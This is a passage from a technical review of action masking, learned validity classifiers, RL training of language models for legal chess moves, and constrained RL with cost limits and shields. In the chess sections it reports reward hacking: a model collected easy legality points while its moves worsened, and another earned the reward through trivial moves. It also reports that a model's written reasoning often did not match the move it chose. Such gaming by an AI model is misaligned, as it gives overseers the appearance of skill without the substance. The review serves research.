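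With 43 actions, "descend" starts at a probability of 2.3%. Once K reaches 5, the bound is 0.016%, or about one attempt in 6,400 turns on the staircase. K grows more slowly as the action becomes rarer in the corridor, because the formula for κ contains π(a | s).

The proof needs a stronger first condition than the one stated. The logit of a falls only if a is worse than the policy's average action, and being worse than the best valid action does not guarantee this. If one valid move leads into a monster, an invalid move that does nothing may be better than average and gain probability. The stronger condition holds in the corridor because a wasted turn delays the reward, and discounting makes a delayed reward worth less.

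Suppression occurs even without a penalty, though by the formula for κ, a penalty would worsen it by making the invalid action's advantage more negative. Zabounidis and colleagues observed suppression in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, where invalid actions do nothing. The unmasked agent's probability of descending in states where this was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. In a MiniHack corridor with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door fell from 9% to below 0.1%. Masked agents kept both probabilities between about 50% and 100%.

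With enough training, the unmasked agents largely recovered. After a billion steps of Craftax, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and on a simpler version of the game the unmasked agent scored slightly higher (19.2 against 18.9). This gap is far smaller than in μRTS, where agents trained for only 500,000 steps and a random choice of unit was much less likely to be valid. A mask therefore seems to matter most when valid actions are scarce and training is short. Suppression probably doesn't fully explain the μRTS results, since those agents rarely found any reward to learn from.

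### What entropy regularization can repair

Entropy regularization is a standard way to stop a policy from giving up on actions too early. It adds a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, H = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. As an action's probability approaches zero, the pressure to raise it grows without limit, while the advantage pushing it down is bounded. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor from this:

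π(a | s*) ≥ exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))),

where r_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. The floor means that suppression eventually stops and the agent can in principle recover.

With realistic settings, however, the floor is far too low to help. Two of the three networks in the study used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which put the floor at exp(−10,000) if the largest reward is 1. Raising it to 1% would take a β of about 22, more than 2,000 times as large, and the bonus would then overwhelm the reward. Even a moderate increase in β spreads probability over invalid actions in every state, so the agent wastes more turns on them. The bonus is also computed only in states the agent visits, so it can keep "descend" probable on an unvisited staircase only through the same shared weights that cause the suppression. The Craftax agents all trained with an entropy bonus but still suppressed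 the action, and they recovered only after reaching staircases often enough to relearn its value. A mask avoids the trade-off because invalid actions contribute nothing to the update.

### The mask needs a correct rule at every step

For Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues wrote the validity function by hand, copying the conditions in the game's code. To descend, for example, the agent must be standing on a ladder and have killed at least eight monsters on that floor. This is practical for a game with a few dozen actions and readable source code.

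A mistake in such a function can be hard to notice. If the function marks a valid action as invalid, the agent never tries it, so training produces no evidence of the mistake and the action stays blocked until someone corrects the code. With the opposite mistake, the agent tries an invalid action, fails and can learn from the failure.

Sometimes the rule is known, but applying it takes a lot of computation. Reboul and colleagues describe engineering problems in which each action refines a building's design, and checking whether the result meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. Computing a full mask would mean simulating every possible refinement, including those the agent would never have tried.

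Language models raise a different difficulty. A model writes its action as text, so its logits belong to fragments of text, and a list of valid actions does not translate directly into a list of valid fragments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, instead write the mask into the prompt as a list of allowed chess moves. A program checks the model's answer, and a move that isn't on the list ends the attempt and earns a fixed penalty. In their formula, the reward for a move a under mask M is

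R(s, a) if a is in M, and −Penalty otherwise.

As the penalty grows towards infinity, the best policy gives moves outside the list zero probability, as an ordinary mask does. With any finite penalty the model can still break the rule, so the program has to keep checking its moves. The program also uses the list to force the model to explore during training. If the model hasn't yet tried the move that a chess engine rates highest, the program removes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again.

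### What a model learns behind a mask

A mask sets the gradient for invalid actions to zero, so training does not directly lower their scores. In the four-action example, suppose all scores start at 1.0 and the agent takes one update of size 0.3 with the mask on. The first action's score rises to 1.2, the second and third fall to 0.9, and the masked action stays at 1.0. Without the mask, the invalid action would now be more likely than two of the valid ones.

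Zabounidis and colleagues saw this on a larger scale. Early in training, their masked Craftax agents gave "descend" a probability of 30% to 50% in states where it was invalid, and relied on the mask to block it. The network's internal features for states where the action was valid and states where it was invalid also stayed correlated at about 0.8 or above.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, compared three ways of handling illegal options while training a chess model to predict the moves in human games. The model predicts four parts of a move separately: the starting square, the destination, the piece and any promotion. The first version used a hard mask on each part, which, for example, removed starting squares that did not hold one of the player's own pieces. The second used a soft penalty on the probability given to illegal options, and the third had no legality rule. Badanin then measured how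 well each version predicted human moves with no mask in place.

| Training method | Prediction loss without a mask |
|---|---|
| Hard mask | 6.43 |
| No legality rule | 3.339 |
| Soft penalty (weight 0.5) | 3.335 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move played. A difference of 3.1 means that the version trained with a hard mask typically gave that move about one twenty-second as much probability. Badanin trained each version once, for half an hour, so the tiny advantage of the soft penalty over no rule may be noise, but the damage from the hard mask is too large to be noise. The final model was trained with the soft penalty. When it plays, a chess library lists the legal moves and the model scores only those. The comparison therefore does not show how well the hard-masked version would have played with a mask still in place.

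This result and Huang and Ontañón's finding that agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully when it was removed both fit the view that the networks had learned the task but only part of the rule. On the largest map, Huang and Ontañón's agents scored 17.4 without the mask, while agents trained with penalties scored 0.5 at best. But they also selected an invalid unit between 64 and 165 times per game on average, depending on the map, in games of at most 200 steps. In μRTS an invalid choice only uses up a turn, so an agent can fail most of the time and still collect resources. The same agent would quickly forfeit under the rules of Kaggle's Game Arena, which allows four attempts at a move. The μRTS mask also covered only two of the eight components of an action, so the agents had to learn the rules for the other six themselves.

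A model can learn the rules of chess without a mask if it sees enough legal play. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on about 525 million positions, each labeled with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. Every labeled move was legal, so training lowered the probability of illegal moves along with all other alternatives to the labeled move. The network chose a legal move in 100% of familiar positions. In positions unlike any in its training data, the rate was between 96.5% and 99.6% on five test sets, and 90.2% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. These tests covered one move at a time. At 97% per move, about 60% of games would contain an illegal move within 30 moves, so a legality check during play is still useful for a model that has learned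 the rules well.

Developers who expect to lose the mask after training can add feasibility classification, which also trains the network to predict which actions are valid. If a checker will still be available, they can use rejection sampling, in which the model proposes actions freely and the checker discards invalid ones.

### MuZero masks only the real move

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, combines an exact mask with learned rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, chose moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, and used a perfect simulator of the game to mask illegal moves at every position in the tree. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that MuZero has no simulator and instead searches inside a model it has learned, which predicts how the game will continue. MuZero applies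 a mask only at the root of the tree, the current position, where it can query the environment for the legal moves.

MuZero's search can consider illegal moves deeper in the tree, but it rarely spends much effort on them. It favors moves to which the policy network assigns high probability, and the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The network is trained to match the share of the search's visits that each root move received. The mask makes that share zero for every illegal move, so training lowers the scores of illegal moves, whereas the masked policy gradient does not change them.

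MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, using 800 simulated continuations per move. AlphaZero needs a list of legal moves for every position it adds to its search tree, while MuZero needs only one list per real move. This makes MuZero's design attractive when applying a rule takes a lot of computation.

To examine MuZero's search, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it with an extra network that converts its internal states into pictures of the board. In Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, the search tree included stones on occupied points and moves played after the game had ended. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurry, which suggests that such positions were unfamiliar to the model. The errors did little harm, because the model's estimate of who had won stayed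 accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Larger searches also kept improving play in Go and Gomoku. In the video games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where the learned model was less accurate, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

MuZero masks illegal moves at the root of its search, where it chooses the move to play, so it never plays one. An illegal move deeper in the search wastes some computation and may distort an estimate. The learned rules therefore only have to be accurate enough for planning.

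## Learning which actions are valid

A mask needs a correct validity function at every step, and in many environments none is available. A robot may train in a simulator that lists its valid actions and then work in a building without such a list. A text adventure game may reveal only that the last command failed. In these cases the agent has to learn ν(s, a) itself, either with a separate predictor that replaces the mask or as part of its policy.

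### Action elimination

Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, trained two networks side by side. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimated the expected return Q(s, a) of every action, and an action elimination network learned to predict which actions were invalid. The elimination network learned from a signal in the environment that showed whether an attempted action was invalid, so nobody had to write the rules down. The DQN then chose the action with the highest estimate among those that the elimination network had not removed.

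A command that fails in one room may work in the next, so an agent should not drop an action after one failure. In *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019), Zahavy and colleagues used a contextual bandit, a method that predicts the result of each choice from a description of the situation and tracks how uncertain the prediction is. The agent removes an action only when its confidence that the action is invalid passes a threshold.

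The threshold matters because even a consistent record of rejections can mislead. In a simplified case, a command that a game has rejected ten times out of ten could still work in up to 26% of similar situations, at 95% confidence. After 300 rejections out of 300, that limit falls to 1%. An agent that is cautious about removing commands therefore wastes more turns on invalid ones, but it removes fewer valid ones, which is the more lasting mistake, as it is with a faulty handwritten mask.

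In text-based games with more than a thousand actions, the combined system learned considerably faster and more robustly than a DQN alone. A long list of actions is hard for a DQN because the highest of a thousand rough estimates is often much too high. Removing invalid actions leaves fewer estimates to choose from. The elimination signal doesn't change the Q-values, so the agent's estimates of reward stay separate from what it has learned about validity.

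### Feasibility classification

Zabounidis and colleagues developed feasibility classification for agents that have an exact mask during training but not afterwards. The agent trains with the true mask, which prevents valid action suppression, and learns to predict that mask at the same time.

The network has a shared encoder, which turns the state into a list of features φ(s). Three small output layers, called heads, use these features. One produces the policy, one estimates the expected return, and one predicts whether each action is valid:

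ν̂(s, a) = σ(h_a(φ(s))),

where h_a is a linear function for action a and σ converts its output to a probability. The correct answers come from the validity function that also produces the mask. Training minimizes

L = L_PPO + λ L_cls,

where L_PPO is the loss of PPO, a standard policy gradient method, L_cls is the classification loss, and λ sets its weight (10 in the experiments). After training, the agent builds its own mask from the actions whose predicted probability of being valid is above 0.5.

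Because the policy and the classifier share an encoder, the classification loss also changes the features the policy uses. Adding the classifier roughly halved the correlation between the features of states where an action was valid and those of states where it was invalid, to about 0.4.

The choice of classification loss matters because most actions are obviously invalid in most states, and an ordinary loss spends much of its effort on these easy cases. The focal loss reduces their influence. For each action it is

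−(1 − p_a)^γ log p_a,

where p_a is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer and γ is a tuning constant (not the discount factor). With γ = 2, the first factor is 0.25 when p_a is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p_a is 0.9. This still treats a mistake about an action the agent would never choose as equal to a mistake about its best move.

Zabounidis and colleagues therefore multiply each action's loss by a weight that depends on how much a mistake in the mask would change the policy:

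w_a(s) = π(a | s) |log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s)|.

Here π_true is the policy under the true mask and π_pred is the policy under the predicted one. The weights in each state are then scaled to sum to 1. The resulting loss is called the KL-balanced loss, after the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Invalid actions get a logit of −20 instead of minus infinity to keep the logarithms finite.

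Suppose the agent is on a staircase, its policy gives "descend" a probability of 60%, and the classifier wrongly rejects it. The two logarithms then differ by about 20, so the weight before scaling is about 0.6 × 20 = 12. For an action with a probability of 1%, the same mistake has a weight of about 0.2.

### What the learned mask costs

The table shows Craftax scores. The first number in each pair is the score with the true mask, and the second is the score when the agent has to rely on its own predictions instead.

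| Training | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mask only | 30.4 → −0.9 | 38.3 → −0.9 | 45.6 → −0.9 |
| Mask and focal loss | 24.6 → 13.7 | 39.2 → 27.5 | 45.0 → 21.2 |
| Mask and KL-balanced loss | 28.7 → 28.6 | 38.1 → 36.4 | 48.8 → 43.2 |
| No mask at any time | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |

Agents trained with only a mask failed completely without it. With the KL-balanced loss, the agents kept most of their score, and the largest network did twice as well as with the focal loss. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% drop from using the learned mask, but this compares its score of 43.2 with the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask. The agent that scored 43.2 with the learned mask scored 48.8 with the true one, so switching to the learned mask lowered its score by about 11%. One likely cause is that the policy trained only with the true mask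 and never encountered a wrong prediction.

A developer who expects to have no mask after training could train without one and get a similar score on the largest network. The main advantage of feasibility classification is then faster training. In the MiniHack corridor, where the agent has to open doors, the largest network needed 65% of the training run to reach a return of 1.0 with the KL-balanced loss and 84% without a mask. All the agents eventually solved this corridor or came close. When the true mask was removed, agents trained with only a mask fell to between 0.1 and 0.3, while those with either classifier stayed at 0.9 or 1.0.

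Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the classifier helps when the true mask remains available. The largest network's score rose from 45.6 to 48.8, but the recurrent network's hardly changed and the feed-forward network's fell slightly. A clearer benefit is that developers can inspect the predictions and correct particular errors.

The method needs correct labels in training, so someone must still write the validity function or have a simulator that provides it. The method therefore suits a robot that trains in simulation better than an agent facing an undocumented system, where rejections may be the only evidence of what is valid. The tests used symbolic descriptions of the state, and predicting validity from camera images may be harder.

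### Why mistakes about rarely valid actions cost most

The learned classifiers were about 99% accurate, but if errors were independent, a mask over Craftax's 43 actions would contain at least one mistake in about a third of states. Most of these mistakes would do little harm. If the mask wrongly blocks a step left, the agent can usually go around, and if the agent tries an invalid action in Craftax, it only loses a turn.

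"Descend" is different because no other action leads to the next floor. Suppose it is valid on one turn in 500. A classifier that always predicts "invalid" would be 99.8% accurate for this action but would keep the agent on the first floor for the whole game. Trying again would not help, because the classifier makes the same prediction for the same state. Average accuracy hides the errors that matter most, so a developer should measure how often the classifier recognizes each rare action when it is valid.

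Training without the mask does not solve the problem, because suppression affects rare actions most. The KL-balanced loss helps because an agent trained with a true mask learns to give "descend" a high probability on a staircase, so the loss gives a large weight to mistakes about that action there.

### Rewarding language models for legal moves

Several groups have instead used reinforcement learning to train language models, which write their moves as text, to produce legal moves without a list of them. A program checks each move during training but not afterwards.

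The models trained in the studies below are small, with 50 million to 14 billion parameters, so their rates don't show how well the best current systems perform. In one of these studies, even gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, chose legal moves 94% of the time without extra chess training.

The studies use GRPO or a close variant of it. For each position, the model writes a group of answers and a program gives each a reward r. The advantage of answer i is

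A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group is illegal and gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that position.

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, started with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and trained it to imitate written explanations and good moves for 12,002 chess positions. It then chose a legal move in 38 of 100 test positions. His reward for reinforcement learning has a gate:

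- −1 for an illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate;
- +1 for correctly identifying checkmate;
- exp(−loss/120) for any other legal move, where the loss is how much worse the move is than the best one according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn.

A move that loses a pawn scores 0.43, and one that loses a queen scores almost 0, which is still much better than −1. An earlier version added separate points for legality and quality. The model learned to collect the easy points for legality while its moves became worse.

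After 500 training steps with the gated reward, 52% of the model's moves were legal. Kshirsagar also trained a version that replaced part of its written reasoning with "silent thoughts", internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself without turning them into words. This version reached 48% by imitation alone and 61% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The rise from 38% to 61% combines two changes, and reinforcement learning accounts for 13 of the 23 points. Each rate was measured on only 100 positions, so its margin of error is roughly 10 points. In a later test on 1,000 positions, 56.7% of the final model's moves were legal.

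In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) worked with ten chess models of 50 million parameters, each trained on the games of one grandmaster. They wanted the models to make fewer illegal moves without changing the players' styles, so the reward did not depend on how good a move was. A legal move earned 1 and malformed notation earned −1. A well-formed but illegal move earned 0.5 minus its edit distance from the nearest legal move, measured as the share of characters that would have to change.

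This partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when every answer is illegal. But it can also reinforce an illegal move, which would lose an actual game just as surely as a nonsense answer. If the model writes "Nf6" when "Ne6" is legal, one character in three is wrong and the reward is 0.17. In a group that also has one legal move and one malformed answer, the average reward is 0.06, so training makes "Nf6" slightly more likely.

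Frisoni and colleagues trained each model for 6,000 steps with eight candidate moves per position. Legality rose for nine of the ten models. Before this training, the models completed between about 78% and 87% of their games against Stockfish's weakest level without an illegal move. These rates are not comparable with Kshirsagar's because they are for whole games rather than single moves. If a game takes 40 moves, a model must play legal moves about 99.5% of the time to complete 82% of its games. The tiny chess models were therefore much more reliable than the language model with 280 times as many parameters, probably because they had trained on millions of games and little else.

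### Legality and playing strength

A model can learn to make legal moves more often without playing better. In Kshirsagar's experiments, the share of positions in which the model found Stockfish's best move stayed at 9% or 10%. Because the best move is always legal, the share of legal moves that were also the best fell from 9 of 38 after imitation to 9 of 61 in the final model. On the 42 positions where the silent version gave a legal move both before and after reinforcement learning, the typical quality of its moves did not change.

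Frisoni and colleagues measured strength over whole games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The five strongest models averaged 64.1% before legality training and 63.6% after it. All ten models drew more often and eight won less often, which may mean they had become more cautious. Restricting the original models to legal moves during play, as a mask does, raised the average to 77.1%. Restricting the trained models gave 77.5%. When a program can list the legal moves, using it during play therefore helps much more than training the model to play legally without it.

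In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that legality and strength can also rise together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. One task was to choose a move without a list of legal ones. They scored each legal move by its rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so a random legal move averages 0.5. The other three tasks were to choose the best of five moves, choose the worst of five, and list all the legal moves of one piece.

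The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning. A "trivial" move pushes a pawn on the edge of the board or shuffles a king or rook. The last column measures how well the model lists a piece's legal moves. It is the number of moves on both the model's list and the true list, divided by the number of distinct moves across the two lists.

| Training | Legal moves | Average rank | Trivial moves | Listing legal moves |
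|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move choice only | 34% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.52 | 4% → 55% | 0.26 → 0.17 |
| All four tasks | 37% → 73% | 0.63 → 0.60 | 5% → 48% | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| All tasks, more data on best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 3% → 12% | 0.46 → 0.79 |
| All tasks, more data on best sequences | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 3% → 25% | 0.47 → 0.75 |
| All tasks, both kinds of data | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 2% → 22% | 0.52 → 0.87 |

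The model that practiced only choosing moves more than doubled its legal-move rate, but its legal moves were little better than random ones. The models in the last three rows improved on both measures. They had first been trained on at least 60 million tokens (short pieces of text), much of it moves that a chess engine recommended. This earlier training probably helped because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good moves that the model already sometimes produces. Kshirsagar's reward also favored good moves, but his model had been trained by imitation on only 12,002 positions, and its play didn't improve.

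### A rule or a pattern

A player who knows how a bishop moves can list its moves and judge whether a particular move is legal, regardless of how the board is drawn. A model can achieve a high legal-move rate with much less knowledge, for example by favoring moves that are almost always legal.

The result in the first row of the table looks like this kind of shortcut. After training, more than half of the model's moves were trivial, and it was worse at listing a piece's legal moves. It could earn the reward by finding one legal move, without knowing which other moves were legal.

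The models with more data learned something closer to the rules. The model in the last row became much better at listing legal moves, which it had practiced. Its score on factual questions about the board also rose, from 59.3% to 82.3%, although reinforcement learning did not include those questions. Some were about whether a particular move was legal or how many legal moves a piece had. The higher score is evidence of a more general skill, but it doesn't show that the model learned this skill from legality rewards alone, because its earlier training had included questions of this type.

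The model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what it has learned. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on more best-move data chose legal moves 98% of the time, but its reasoning often had no connection to the move it chose. In one example, the reasoning was about moving the king and rooks, but the model then moved a pawn. The reasoning of models trained on sequences of moves matched their choices more closely.

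Kshirsagar tested his silent version more directly by replacing its thoughts with the same fixed vector in every position. The legal-move rate stayed at 58%, and random vectors of the same size gave 60%. The original thoughts were also nearly identical from one board to the next. So the model was not using them to check a particular move against the board, and whatever it had learned about legality must have been elsewhere in the network.

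Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, where any empty square is a legal move. The best model made legal moves 100% of the time but found the best move only 71% to 74% of the time. Accuracy on both measures fell when the board was shown as a text diagram instead of described in words. For the best model, the rate of best moves dropped from 73% to 44%. Replacing the symbols X and O with random characters reduced accuracy less.

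Nagar and Tan then examined the models' internal activations. Before reinforcement learning, the activations already fully encoded information such as whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. Training made some of this information more prominent but added no new information about strategy or symmetry. This is consistent with the models learning to make better use of cues in the prompt, such as the word "empty". However, most of this analysis concerned choosing the best move. To follow the rules of tic-tac-toe, an agent only needs to read reliably which squares are empty.

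Chess is a stricter test because whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, including whether the move exposes the king to attack. The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues still chose mostly legal moves on boards very unlike its training data, which suggests that a model can learn much of the rule from enough varied examples. The rate of legal moves on familiar positions doesn't measure how much of the rule a model has learned, so developers also need to test it with unusual boards, other formats and direct questions about the rules. Code that states the rules, like the checker Lou and colleagues had a language model write, is easier to examine because a developer can read it and run it on any position.

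## Cost limits and shields in reinforcement learning

The validity function evaluates one action in one state, which is not enough when harm comes later or builds up over many actions. A car heading for a cliff breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but beyond some point braking no longer helps. A web agent may be allowed to send a site a hundred requests but not ten thousand, even though each request is valid. Researchers handle such cases in two main ways. A cost limit caps the average harm that an agent's policy causes. A shield identifies actions that could lead to a forbidden state and blocks them.

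### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary kind. The agent's task is to

maximize J_r(π) = E[Σ_t r_t] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ_t c_t] ≤ d,

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over episodes played with policy π. If the cost is 1 on every unsafe step and 0 otherwise, J_c is the expected number of unsafe steps per episode.

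Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit is easier to set than a fixed penalty. A designer can directly specify a limit, such as 25 unsafe steps per episode, but can't tell before training how many violations a given penalty will produce. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, like the μRTS agents that stopped harvesting.

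### The Lagrangian method

The standard way to train under a limit is to use a penalty that adjusts itself:

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(θ) − λ(J_c(θ) − d).

Here θ stands for the policy network's parameters, and the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training improves the policy on the combined reward r − λc, and after each batch of episodes it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

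where η is a step size. The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose d = 25, η = 0.02 and λ starts at 0. A shortcut earns 3 points of reward but takes two unsafe steps, so it is worth 3 − 2λ to the agent. The costs in this table are invented for illustration.

| Batch | Average cost | λ after the update | Worth of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
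| 1 | 75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 35 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The multiplier keeps rising through the third batch, although the cost is already falling. It peaks when the cost reaches the limit, so the cost drops well below 25. The multiplier then falls until the shortcut's reward again exceeds its penalty, and the cycle can repeat. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a refined update that damps these oscillations. It also cites a proof that, under mild conditions, the max–min problem has the same best value as the original constrained problem.

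### What an average limit leaves open

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have episodes with many unsafe steps. If nine episodes have no unsafe steps and the tenth has 250, the average is 25, which meets a limit of 25. Many algorithms also discount future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start. Designers can instead limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold, or the average cost of the worst episodes, but they usually limit the plain average.

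A cost limit of zero would rule out every violation by the policy that training is meant to produce, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. It does not prevent violations during training. The multiplier rises only after violations have happened, so the agent has to commit some to learn.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues measured this with an agent that drives through a simulated town (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, 2026). It must avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, breaks a rule or runs out of time. The table shows results for Lagrangian training with d = 0 on the larger of two maps, averaged over three runs of 500,000 steps.

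| Step size η | Final return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

A return of about 0.6 means the agent reliably reaches the goal. The two middle values are about two-thirds and one-third of that, which suggests two runs and one run, respectively, learned the task. Raising the penalty faster therefore reduced violations largely by stopping the agent from learning to drive to the goal, and about 200 violations still occurred.

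### Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to respect the limit at every update. Each update makes the best small change to the policy that is predicted to keep the cost within d, instead of gradually adjusting a penalty on cost. In theory, each such update satisfies the constraint, but the practical algorithm uses approximations and so satisfies it only approximately.

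In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for comparing such methods. Robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes every episode. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, an older relative of PPO. The table gives averages over 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO equals 1.

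| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit by the end of training but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but stayed far above the limit, which Ray and colleagues attribute to its approximation errors. Some loss of reward is unavoidable, since the unconstrained agents scored well partly by taking unsafe actions. But with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward, so the constraint seems to have kept it from learning to walk usefully.

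### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions from the first step of training. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-liter hot-water tank and learns to use as little heating energy as possible.

1. *Write the rule.* The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). For the tank, G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) mean that it must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) requires a newly opened valve to stay open for at least three seconds. A matching formula covers closing.
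2. *Model the environment.* The model needs only the facts that bear on the rule. Between 1 and 2 liters per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The model leaves out energy use, which the agent has to learn.
3. *Find the safe states.* A program treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst choice the model allows. It starts with the forbidden states and adds every state in which each available action could lead to a state already in the set. It repeats this until there is nothing to add. The states left over are safe.
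4. *List the safe actions.* In a safe state, the shield allows an action only if every outcome in the model is another safe state. At least one such action always exists, because otherwise step 3 would have removed the state.

Suppose the valve is closed and the tank holds 94 liters. Opening the valve breaks no rule immediately, but the level could rise to 96, 98 and then 100 before the valve can close again. From 93 liters, the level would reach at most 99 in that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. Closing the valve at 3 liters could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. The full game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

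### Before or after the agent's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. It works like an action mask but also accounts for later consequences. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. This version can protect an already trained agent because it requires no changes to the agent.

When a shield replaces an action, the training algorithm can either penalize the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that careless replacement can slow exploration and obscure the link between actions and rewards.

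In one gridworld that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, a robot had to visit two areas without hitting a wall or another moving robot. It found the best route only when it gave the shield a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. When it proposed a single action or was penalized for rejected ones, it stayed safe but settled on a worse route. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine must surface, without changing the agent's performance.

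### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If a faulty pipe let in 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters could raise the level to 102 liters. The rule must also cover every harm that matters, the sensors must report the state correctly, and the agent must start in a safe state. Designers can keep the model small by leaving out features that don't affect safety. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones.

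A worst-case model can also leave the agent with no safe action. A drone can never rule out a collision if other aircraft may behave in any way. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the risk of a violation is below a threshold. But small risks add up. Suppose a rule permits a 10% chance of failure over four steps, and one action carries a 10% chance each time. Taking it once is acceptable, but a shield that checks at each step only whether the agent could behave safely from then on would allow it all four times, for a total risk of 34%.

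*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the total risk into shares for each step and trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible. The shield accepts an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup policy is within the current step's share. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

If the designer knows the exact transition probabilities, the shield's guarantee holds from the start of training. If the agent has to estimate them, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only after the agent has tried every action in every state many times. The number of trials required grows with (H/ε′)², where H is how many steps ahead the shield looks and ε′ is the tolerated error. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, that factor alone is a million. These trials include the dangerous actions the shield is meant to block. A third version learns the risk directly, without a model,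 and its guarantee applies once learning has converged.

### Penalties, cost limits and shields compared

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Violations during training | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | How to detect a violation, and a suitable penalty | The agent learns by committing them | Total, if the penalty stops the agent from exploring |
| Cost limit | How to detect a violation, and a limit d | The agent learns by committing them | Often large, as in Safety Gym |
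| Shield with a known model | The rule and everything that can affect it | None, if the model is right | Whatever the blocked actions would have earned |
| Shield with learned risk | How to detect a violation, sometimes the rule | Some, until the estimates are accurate | Usually small in recent tests |

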